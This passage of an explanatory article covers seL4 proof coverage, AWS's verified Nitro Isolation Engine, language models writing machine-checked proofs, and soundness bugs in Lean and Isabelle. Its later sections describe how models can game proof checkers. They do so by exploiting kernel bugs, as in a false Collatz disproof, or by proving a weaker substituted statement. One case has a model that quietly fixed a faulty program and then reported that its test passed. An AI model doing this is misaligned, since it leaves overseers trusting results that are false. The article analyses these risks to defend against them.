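Every processor architecture needs its own proof, because the kernel manages page tables and registers differently on each. By late 2026 the main results were as follows:

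| Configuration | Proved | Not covered or still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and machine code | |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Functional correctness | Security |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness (2024), integrity (2025) and confidentiality (August 2026) | System initialisation, which Proofcraft has begun |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and machine code | |
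| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Functional correctness (June 2026) | Security |
| 64-bit Intel | Functional correctness | Security and virtual machines |
| One kernel shared by several cores | | Functional correctness |

The result for 64-bit Arm matters because most newer Arm processors are 64-bit. Proofcraft plans to port the RISC-V proof of MCS to 64-bit Arm. That proof covers functional correctness but not security, so users will still have to choose between time budgets and the confidentiality theorem.

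The confidentiality proof requires a fixed schedule, and another change in 2026 made this less inconvenient. Developers used to have to build a single schedule into the kernel for the life of the system. A virtual machine might need long turns while it starts up, but keeping them afterwards makes the other partitions respond slowly. Since version 15.0.0, a system can load schedules while it runs, so it can start with long turns and then switch to short ones. Proofcraft verified this change along with the code.

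For its work on several cores, Proofcraft runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, an arrangement called a multikernel. This avoids the hard part of the problem, because no two cores change the same kernel data at the same time. Each copy still handles one operation at a time, as the existing proof requires, but Proofcraft has to prove that the copies don't interfere with each other. The system can use all the cores, but the division between them is static, so it can't simply move a program to whichever core is free.

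Companies use seL4 mainly in products where a security breach could endanger people or expose secrets. The Chinese carmaker NIO builds its vehicle operating system on seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of seL4 with RapidEdge, its mission software for autonomous aircraft, as part of a DARPA programme. However, the proofs don't cover every configuration a product might use, and the seL4 Foundation has found defects in the unverified multicore kernel.

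### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Another large Isabelle/HOL proof covers software in commercial use at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS rents out virtual machines, and those of different customers can share one computer. A program called a hypervisor has to keep them apart. In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of its hypervisor that only keeps virtual machines apart, and has since made it available on all its servers with Graviton5 processors.

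The engine's main task is to control a set of page tables. An operating system inside a virtual machine translates each program's addresses into addresses it treats as physical. The processor then uses the engine's tables to translate these into real physical addresses. If two customers' virtual machines both use page 5, the engine's tables might map one to real page 900 and the other to real page 2,000. If a bug mapped both to real page 900, each customer could read the other's data.

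AWS's engineers wrote the engine in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and planned for verification from the start. The announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, while slides from AWS (2026) report 330,000 lines of proof. According to the slides, the engineers proved functional correctness, memory safety and the absence of run-time errors. They also proved integrity and confidentiality, so that no information flows between virtual machines without authorisation.

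The engine is only one component of the Nitro hypervisor, so an Amazon article, *Isabelle/HOL*, is too generous in calling it "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". But it matters most for isolation, and AWS is relying on the same idea as the HACMS engineers did, in which a small verified part confines a much larger unverified one. Unlike most seL4 users, AWS designs the processor, writes the hypervisor and runs the data centres, so it can check for itself whether many of the proof's assumptions hold.

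## Language models that write verification proofs, 2024 to 2026

Most of the expense of seL4's proof was labor. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to do this kind of work. The first models they tested on seL4 could prove only short lemmas. By October 2026, two researchers at MIT had used newer models to verify a whole Unix-like kernel in 102 days.

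### Why a wrong proof does little harm

Language models often write text that looks right but is wrong. In an Isabelle proof, a model may name a lemma that doesn't exist or apply a rule that doesn't fit the goal. Isabelle then reports an error and creates no theorem, so the model can try again. Milner's design already treated every proof procedure outside the logical kernel as untrusted, and a language model is another such procedure. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) concluded in *Prediction* that writing proof scripts is one of the best uses for language models.

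Because Isabelle reliably rejects invalid proofs, it is also worthwhile for a model to guess. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain lemma on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Isabelle identifies any valid proof without anyone having to read the failed attempts. If the model wrote 256 versions of an ordinary program, someone would have to work out which ones were correct.

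Isabelle can't check whether a model has proved the intended statement, so researchers have to fix the statement in advance. They also have to reject any script that contains `sorry`, a command that accepts a goal without proof so that the user can return to it later. Both precautions assume that the checker has no flaw for a model to exploit.

### AutoReal: whole proofs in one go

In 2024, the best result on seL4 came from GPT-4, which proved 27.06% of the 340 theorems in the Selene benchmark. These theorems were fairly easy, with human proofs of one to five lines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a broader set of seL4 theorems with a newer model, GPT-4o, which proved only 5.6% of them.

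Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, wanted a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. They further trained an open model with seven billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs, each with an explanation of what it does to the goal. Their system, AutoReal, writes a complete proof without any feedback from Isabelle and gets up to 256 attempts per theorem.

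The project's repository divides seL4's proofs into ten parts and names the important files in each. Zhang and colleagues took one file from each part and tested AutoReal on every theorem in it. It proved 341 of 660, or 51.67%:

| Part of the seL4 proofs | Proved | Theorems | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| capDL interface | 89 | 123 | 72% |
| Access control | 47 | 84 | 56% |
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 57 | 105 | 54% |
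| Design proof | 26 | 55 | 47% |
| Confidentiality | 101 | 233 | 43% |
| Code proof | 13 | 46 | 28% |
| Four other parts | 8 | 14 | 57% |

AutoReal proved 37% of the theorems with five attempts at each. Going from 128 attempts to 256 raised the rate from 50% to just under 52%, so more attempts probably wouldn't have proved most of the remaining theorems.

For each theorem in the test, AutoReal also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. Someone proving a new theorem has no such list, and finding the right facts among thousands is often the hard part. Of the 105 theorems about invariants, the trained model proved 57 with the list and 24 without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to supply these facts.

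The 341 proofs AutoReal found were short, averaging just under two commands each (670 in total). AutoReal also explained every command in English, and 94 of these explanations were inaccurate, even though Isabelle had accepted all the proofs. Most of the inaccurate explanations were of `done`, a command that only ends a proof.

AutoReal produced both successful and failed attempts at one lemma from the confidentiality proof. In a successful attempt, it first unfolded a few definitions while keeping Isabelle from splitting the goal into cases. In a failed one, it unfolded many definitions at once, followed this with a step that had little to do with the resulting goal, and ended with `auto`, which couldn't finish the proof. AutoReal never received the intermediate goals, so it couldn't detect that the first step had made the goal harder to prove.

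### Stepwise: searching one command at a time

He and colleagues gave their system, Stepwise, access to those intermediate goals. Their main example is a theorem about swapping two capabilities:

```
{ every object is valid, and each capability
  is allowed in the slot it is moving to }
    cap_swap c a c' b
{ every object is valid }
```

An object is valid here if, among other things, it contains no dangling references. The human proof has three lines:

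```
apply (simp add: cap_swap_def)
apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs | simp split del: if_split)+
done
```

The first line replaces `cap_swap` with its definition, which stores each capability in the other's slot. The second line alternates between `wp`, the tool that calculates weakest preconditions, and the simplifier until no goals remain. This line also uses an earlier lemma, `set_cap_valid_objs`, about storing a single capability.

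Stepwise could find such a proof as follows:

1. The language model reads the current goal and suggests 128 possible next commands.
2. Isabelle runs each one. Suppose the model suggests `by (simp add: cap_swap_def)`. This names the right definition, but `by` has to finish the whole proof, so Isabelle rejects it.
3. A repair program takes the facts named in rejected commands and combines them with common proof commands. One of the results is the correct first line. If a suggestion names a lemma that doesn't exist, the program tries real lemmas with similar names.
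4. Quickcheck and Nitpick, another tool that looks for counterexamples, test the new goals. Stepwise discards any goal that is false or that repeats an earlier one.
5. Stepwise ranks the remaining goals and returns to step 1 with the best of them, at most five at a time. When the model suggests `wp` with `set_cap_valid_objs` and the simplifier, no goals are left and the proof is complete.
6. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer tries the 16 most promising goals.

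The search ranks each goal by the average log probability that the model assigned to the commands leading to it. A goal reached by two commands with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores (ln 0.5 + ln 0.2) / 2 = −1.15, just ahead of a goal reached by one command with probability 0.3, which scores −1.20. Multiplying the probabilities instead would rank the two-command goal lower, at 0.1 against 0.3, and the search would keep abandoning longer proofs.

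The filter in step 4 saves a lot of work. For one theorem about adding signed machine words, the model generated 8,445 commands. About 44% led to goals that Stepwise already had, and 52% of the rest led to goals with a counterexample, leaving roughly 2,250 to pursue.

The theorems came from FVELER, a dataset of 29,125 theorems from seL4. He and colleagues trained on 26,081 of them and tested on about 2,790 of the remaining 3,044, the ones that were still valid. The better of their two models, again with seven billion parameters, proved 2,167, which they report as 77.6%. (Their failure analysis lists 692 unsolved theorems, which would make the rate 75.8%.) Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%.

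Most of the theorems that Stepwise solved have short proofs. The human proofs of all the solved theorems make up only 36.2% of the proof lines in the test, and the success rate falls to around 20% for theorems whose human proof is longer than ten lines. He and colleagues also measured how much of each human proof Stepwise needs to see before it can finish the rest, and from this they estimate that it could save experts 71.1% of their effort. But this average gives a lemma with a one-line proof as much weight as one with a hundred-line proof, so the 36.2% is a better guide to how much of seL4's proof Stepwise could have written by itself.

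He and colleagues logged 7.77 million commands that Stepwise tried on 241 theorems it failed to prove. Isabelle rejected 70% of the commands. In 61% of these rejections, the command named a lemma, method or constant that didn't exist, and in another 18% the command didn't fit the goal. AutoReal's list of facts would have prevented many of the errors involving nonexistent names, which is one reason not to compare the two systems' scores directly. In most failed searches, Stepwise got more than ten steps into a proof before it ran out of attempts.

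### Had the models seen the answers?

seL4's proofs have been public for years, so the original models may have read them before either team started. Both teams kept the test theorems out of their own training data, but neither could remove them from what the models had learned earlier.

The AutoReal and Stepwise papers compared the machine's proofs with the human ones. Of AutoReal's successful proofs, 93.55% differed from the originals. Stepwise's proofs resembled the originals less as they got longer, and even among those of one or two lines, only 16.7% were identical. In one case, the human proof was a single line that used several lemmas written for the purpose, while Stepwise used none of them and needed 29 steps. These differences make copying unlikely, though the 29-step proof would be harder to maintain.

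A model can benefit from having read a proof without reproducing it, so the results before training are more informative. Stepwise's two models proved 0.0% and 0.1% of the theorems with the same search but no training on seL4, and AutoReal's original model proved one of 105. These models couldn't use whatever they remembered without further training.

Stepwise's evaluation also has the problem that most of the test theorems were sampled at random, so the training data included neighbouring theorems from the same files. The exception is a group of theorems from three parts of the project that He and colleagues left out of training. Stepwise proved 69.8% of these, which is the fairest figure for how it would do on a new part of seL4.

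### Larger models on whole projects

AutoReal and Stepwise show what small, cheap models can do, rather than the best ones. He and colleagues chose small models because their search needs thousands of suggestions per theorem, and a commercial model cost about $4.10 per theorem. They also gave the capability-swapping theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in late 2025. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. But neither could look up lemmas or inspect goals itself, and the stronger models of 2026 usually work as agents that can do both.

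An early report on such an agent, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person to manage the project. Within about a year, it needed much less management. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Dmitriy Traytel (2026), who develops tools that connect AI agents to Isabelle, describes giving Claude models a recent paper in financial mathematics and asking for a proof of its main result in Isabelle/HOL. He wanted a project that could run while he was on holiday. A stronger model, Fable 5, worked until it reached its usage limit, and then Opus 5 continued from its notes and plans.

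After three weeks, the models had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines. Traytel had mostly encouraged them to keep going, and occasionally suggested looking in Isabelle's public archive of proofs before defining a new concept. He used an ordinary subscription. For comparison, the 2009 proof of seL4 has about 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. However, models tend to write longer proofs than people do, and Claude had a published paper to follow. A proof about a new kernel has no such paper, and the seL4 team spent much of its time finding invariants.

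Anthropic has run the same kind of project on a larger scale. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, another proof assistant. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### No crashes in 239 test programs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this capacity to ordinary software. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds bugs in open-source libraries by fuzzing, or running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that pass it an input and check for crashes. Fuzzing can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

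Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test programs, from 123 libraries, don't crash on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to fix some of them before it could prove anything about the affected libraries.

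Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the total length at 180 million lines, which is about 750,000 per test program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq, the proof assistant Claude used, checks them with a small logical kernel like Isabelle's. People need to read only the theorem and the model of the computer it refers to.

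That model describes a RISC-V processor running Linux, and the test programs use a single thread. Most computers that run these libraries have Intel, AMD or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The proofs therefore don't directly cover the versions people use, although a bug in a library's source code would usually show up on all these processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first step towards covering those versions. Two security companies used frontier models, with guidance from experts, to prove how a complete Linux program behaves on x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

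A test program also calls only some of a library's functions, in a particular way. The theorem doesn't cover an application that calls them in a different order or from several threads. A program can also produce wrong results without crashing. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would pass unless an assertion in the code caught the error.

### A kernel in 102 days

A better comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify all 6,657 lines of it (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 per line of kernel code, which is ten times seL4's ratio in 2009.

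xv6 wasn't designed for verification, and it does most of the things that seL4's designers avoided. It runs on several processor cores, allows interrupts while the kernel is working, and can pause one kernel operation to run another. Devices write directly to memory. To keep the proof manageable, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used separation logic, in which a proof about one piece of code mentions only the data that this code owns. Data shared between cores belongs to a lock. A core that takes the lock owns the data until it releases the lock, so the proof can treat the data as private until then. The proof must show that the data satisfies its invariant again when the core releases the lock.

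The proof begins with the bytes of the compiled kernel and the official RISC-V description in Sail. It therefore covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the handling of the TLB (the processor's cache of recent address translations), all of which seL4's main proofs assume to be correct. It also covers power failures at any moment. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the RISC-V description.

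In other respects Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved less than the seL4 team did. They have no proof that a program keeps making progress, whereas every seL4 call returns. They also assume that memory operations take effect in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard requires. The three results compare as follows:

| | Test programs from 123 libraries | xv6 | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | Compiled test programs | Compiled kernel and seven user programs | Kernel's C code, and its machine code on some processors |
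| Crashes and memory errors | None on inputs under 64 MB | None in the kernel | None in the verified C code |
| Correct results | Only what the code's own assertions check | Console output for a range of commands | Effect of every kernel call |
| Several cores | No | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No | In some configurations, apart from timing |

The proofs about libraries are by far the weakest of the three for any single piece of software. Their number is new, because a team that spends years on each proof can't cover 123 libraries.

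Kaashoek and Zeldovich were also far more involved than Traytel. They planned the proof in detail and helped design its intermediate layers, and their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper. Even if both did nothing else for 102 days, they spent less than seven person-months on the work. They started with a mature logic and a ready-made processor description, while the seL4 team spent about nine person-years on general tools and libraries, so the models don't account for the whole difference. But they almost certainly account for more than a small part of it, since people would have needed years to write 1.6 million lines.

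### Writing the specification

Even if language models can write the proofs, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the recent projects support their argument. Google's project already had the test programs. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries partly because "does not crash" means much the same for all of them, so nobody had to write down what each library is for.

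It is easy to underestimate what a specification leaves out. The blogger kirancodes discusses a file-compression program that its developers verified in Lean. One of the main theorems is roughly this:

```
for all data under 1 GB:   decompress (compress data) = data
```

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compression program compresses anything, because a program whose two functions both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files that the program didn't create, including damaged files and files that an attacker has constructed.

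The formal model of a program can also be wrong. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Agents have completed 4,071 functions and proved theorems about them. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and Andrews and Zhang check that each copy matches the real Python by testing both on tens of thousands of inputs, which provides good evidence but not a proof. The method is excellent for finding bugs, which anyone can confirm by running Python, but weaker for showing that there are none.

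Traytel's project shows how a user can face the same difficulty. He calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics and says he can't discuss the mathematical aspects of the proof. Isabelle guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether those definitions have the same meaning as in the original paper.

The usual reply is that models and other tools can help with specifications too. Theorem's *lf-lean* points out that much programming work changes how a program is written but not what it does. For such work, the specification is that the new version must behave like the old one, and a tool can generate it automatically. Theorem built a tool that writes this specification for translations of Rocq code into Lean and checks the model's translation against it. The approach would suit the many companies that want to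 move old C code to a safer language. However, it carries over any mistakes in the old version, so a faithful translation of Bentley's binary search would still fail on very long lists.

Models can also write specifications that nobody has to trust. The xv6 proof has a specification for every function in the kernel, which Claude helped write, but these specifications don't appear in the final theorem. If one is too weak, the proofs that depend on it fail, and if it claims too much, the function won't satisfy it. This removes much of the work of getting specifications right by hand, because a big proof has thousands of these intermediate specifications and only a few top-level ones.

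People still have to read those few, and models can make that easier, for example by deliberately breaking a program to check whether the specification rules out the broken version, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made their top-level theorem easier to judge by stating it in terms of screen output. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages, and nothing else. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they suggest running xv6 and typing the command.

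## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

All of seL4's theorems depend on Isabelle accepting only valid proofs. A soundness bug puts every theorem in doubt, because a proof assistant that accepts one contradiction can prove anything. Isabelle has had few such bugs in about forty years, and an author was unlikely to use one by accident. But in 2026 researchers began using language models to search for soundness bugs, mainly in Lean, and found several within weeks.

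### Isabelle's record

Isabelle's best-known soundness bugs concern overloading, which gives one name different meanings for different types. The sign +, for example, has one definition for natural numbers and another for integers. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) explains that overloading is part of the logic in Isabelle/HOL, whereas other descendants of Gordon's HOL treat it as notation. A user can declare a constant first and define it later, one type at a time. By then other definitions may already refer to it, so Isabelle has to check that no definition depends on itself.

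In 2005 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted some overloaded definitions that led to contradictions. According to Paulson and colleagues, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu later found another gap, in which the circle passes through the definition of a type. Three lines are enough to show the idea:

```
declare   c                (a constant, to be defined later)
type      T = {True, c}
define    c = "T has two different members"
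```

If c is true, T contains only True, so it has one member and c is false. If c is false, T contains True and False, so it has two members and c is true. Neither definition refers directly to itself, and Isabelle's check didn't follow the dependency from c to T and back.

In September 2015 Ramana Kumar used this gap to prove a falsehood in the then-current version of Isabelle, which gave no warning. The mailing-list debate that followed was partly about whether this was a bug. Makarius Wenzel, who maintains Isabelle, pointed out that the manual made users responsible for their type definitions. Nipkow replied that nobody wanted or needed such circular definitions, that a fix had been available for a year, and that certification agencies were now worried. Isabelle has since adopted a stricter check. Kunčar and Popescu proved that it rules out contradictions of this kind, and *A Mechanised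 Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives a machine-checked consistency proof. Kunčar also searched Isabelle's libraries and its public archive and found no such definitions, so none of the theorems there had depended on the gap.

A 2025 proof of a falsehood used a different route, which bypasses Isabelle's logical kernel. Isabelle can translate a long calculation into a program, run it, and accept the answer as an equation. This is much faster than deriving each step, but users have to trust the translation and the compiler as well as the kernel.

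Lean has a similar shortcut. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Under its logical definition, the function should return an empty text when asked for one byte at an astronomically large position. The compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same extract was both empty and not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines. Asking Lean which axioms the proof used would have shown an extra one for the compiled calculation.

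A recent fault in Isabelle affected its batch build, not its logic. The build, which checks a whole project, is supposed to reject unfinished proofs marked with `sorry`, but in the December 2025 release it didn't. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traced this to a default option that made the build treat commands as if a person were typing them interactively, which allows `sorry`. A new release replaced the faulty one in January 2026. A text search for `sorry` would still have found the unfinished proofs.

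These faults matter more if the person writing a proof wants to cheat. Weber warned in 2015 that Isabelle had been developed in a community of people who act in good faith. An Isabelle file can contain ML code that changes how Isabelle processes the rest of the file, so the absence of error messages is little evidence that a stranger's proof is valid.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

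Developers often train language models by rewarding every proof that the checker accepts. A false proof that gets through earns the same reward as a valid one, so this training can teach a model to exploit soundness bugs, even though the model isn't malicious in the way a human forger is. Models can also try many more strange inputs than a person would.

*Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's logical kernel. Lean 4 added features to the logical kernel, including nested inductive types, that the earlier proof of Lean's consistency didn't directly cover.

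On 25 July 2026 Kumar, who had demonstrated Isabelle's gap in 2015, published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for almost a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, and so did nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

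*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes a bug in how Lean's logical kernel handled nested inductive types. A nested inductive type is a datatype that refers to itself inside another type. Suppose a type called Box takes two arguments, the type of its contents and a number that it never uses. A tree could then be either a leaf or a Box of trees. To process this definition, the logical kernel made a special version of Box for trees. This version left out the unused argument, so the logical kernel never checked that the argument was a number. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a falsehood.

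Lean normally catches such an expression when it reads the source file. But users can also write programs that construct definitions and send them straight to the logical kernel, as the false disproof did.

nanoda did check the unused argument, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts a field from a record, such as the first half of a pair, it names the type of record. nanoda didn't verify that name. The disproof put an expression with a wrong name exactly where Lean's logical kernel checked nothing, so each checker missed the error for its own reason. Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug about a week earlier, and the disproof passed only the older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't exclude that the model had seen the bug report.

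On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Within an hour, the Lean team had a repair that makes the logical kernel check the unused arguments too. A later change also rejects definitions that use such arguments in irregular ways.

### What a second checker catches

More bugs followed. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's release notes (2026) had already credited Patrick Hulin with finding another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched Lean's logical kernel with the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), he reported three more ways to prove a contradiction. With the Collatz case, that gives four tests of whether a second checker helps:

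| Flaw in Lean's own checker | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| It skipped an unused argument in a nested type | An old version accepted the false proof because of a separate bug |
| Whether it treated two expressions as equal depended on what it had compared before | It rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built |
| It sometimes answered "not a proposition" when it should have reported an error | It accepted the false proof too |
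| A counter for memory use could overflow, which corrupted memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | It was unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Two checkers are better than one, but they don't fail independently. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can make the same mistake, and some checkers copy parts of others. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was translated from the official checker's.

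The Collatz case revived an old dispute about how to design a proof assistant. Lean stores each proof as a complete object that other programs can check, while Isabelle, following Milner, normally discards the proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed.

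Paulson's best argument is that Isabelle/HOL constructs inductive types outside its logical kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Systems like Lean build these types into the kernel, so a mistake in how it handles them can make a false statement provable. Constructing them outside the kernel is laborious, and Paulson compares it to breaking rocks. Isabelle's history supports his argument, since its worst bugs came from overloading, a feature it had added to the logic. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

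De Moura's best argument is about proofs from untrusted people or models. A stored proof can go to a checker in a separate process as plain data, so the checker never runs the author's code. Forbidding programs that construct definitions wouldn't stop a cheat, who could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter Lean's memory. An independent checker also forces a cheat to find a second bug, and Lean (2026) runs a public site where anyone can submit a checker. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a mistake. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other mistakes that Selsam's first search had found. The false proofs that OpenAI's agent built are clearer examples, although in each case researchers found the bug by looking for it, not because two checkers disagreed.

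Paulson is right that a smaller logical kernel should have fewer bugs, but that doesn't make it safe to run a stranger's Isabelle file. One could combine a simple logic with several small checkers by exporting the proofs to them. Comparing the number of bugs found so far in Lean and Isabelle isn't fair, because strong AI models have searched Lean's code. Isabelle would need a similar search first.

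### Checkers with their own proofs

Researchers can also verify the checker itself. Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Candle* for a version of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic.

Candle also removes weaknesses that HOL Light inherited from its programming language, OCaml. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions that OCaml allowed programs to change a text after creating it. A user could therefore prove a theorem and then edit it to state something else. Candle uses CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. The compiled program includes a library for calculating with large numbers and code that reclaims unused memory. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* describes the verification of both.

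Candle's theorem still has assumptions. A result of Kurt Gödel's implies that higher-order logic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The proof therefore needs an extra assumption, roughly that a suitable universe of sets exists. Users also have to trust the processor and HOL4, which checked the proof.

Lean's equivalent, con-leche, appeared in October 2026. Claude wrote it in Lean and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean project. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that there are sets for which all the accepted statements are true. No sets can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the missing check in the Collatz case. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library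 of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official checker.

con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the official Lean checker, with its history of bugs, checked the proof. Unlike Candle's, the proof doesn't cover the compiler and the runtime, where one of Selsam's three bugs was. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof should fail at least one of the two. A single command now runs both, along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official checker.

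Neither Candle nor con-leche reads Isabelle files, so seL4's proofs would need translating before either could check them. In 2015 Wenzel didn't expect a verified version of Isabelle soon, because its critical parts were too large and complex.

### A theorem that says something else

A perfect checker would still accept a true theorem that doesn't mean what its reader thinks. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes how a model can replace a problem with an easier one and solve that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. In one case, two engineers gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported that it passed.

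Such a replacement can be very hard to see. Suppose a program copies its input into a buffer of a fixed size, and someone asks a model to prove that it never writes past the end. Let `written n` be the number of bytes it writes for input n. The model might prove the first of these statements instead of the second:

```
proved:      ∀n. size - written n ≥ 0
intended:    ∀n. written n ≤ size
```

The statements "buffer size − bytes written ≥ 0" and "bytes written ≤ buffer size" are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in the natural numbers, where Isabelle and Lean both define 3 − 5 as 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. If an input makes a program write 100 bytes to a 64-byte buffer, the first statement becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and the second becomes 100 ≤ 64, which is false. The first statement is true of every program, including one with a buffer overflow, so Isabelle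 proves it without using any information about the program.

A model can also leave the theorem unchanged and alter what comes before it. Rute (2025) gives the example of inconsistent variables placed above the theorem. If a file assumes a natural number k with k < 0, any theorem that uses this assumption can be proved, because no such number exists.

Lean has a tool called comparator that guards against some of these tricks. A person writes the statement in one file, the model supplies a proof in another, and the tool checks that the proof proves exactly that statement. Rute had proposed such a comparison in May 2025. Comparator would stop a model from changing the assumptions, but if the person had written the first statement about the buffer, it would accept the proof. Breaking the program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet, would expose the mistake at once, because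 the statement would still be true of the broken program.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet 256 dollars on whether experts will notice such problems in time. Max wins if, by September 2027, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but nobody finds a flaw in it for 48 hours. The flaw could be either a soundness bug or a misleading statement. Max expects training to produce models that cheat well enough for this to happen. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will catch them, because a false proof tends to behave oddly when someone inspects it in a new way. For example, the definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error if someone prints it as ordinary source code and loads it back into Lean. That check wouldn't reveal anything wrong with the statement about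 the buffer, which is ordinary, valid Lean.

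## What a verified kernel can guarantee about AI software running on it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose its next action, such as running a command or paying a bill. Agents often read text from strangers, who can hide instructions for the model in it. This attack is called prompt injection. Developers therefore limit what an agent can do, usually with tools that depend on the Linux kernel, so anyone who controls the kernel can remove those limits.

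### The falling cost of finding flaws in Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that a single run of the company's automated system found 948 privilege-escalation flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Such flaws let someone with an ordinary account gain the full powers of the administrator, or "root".

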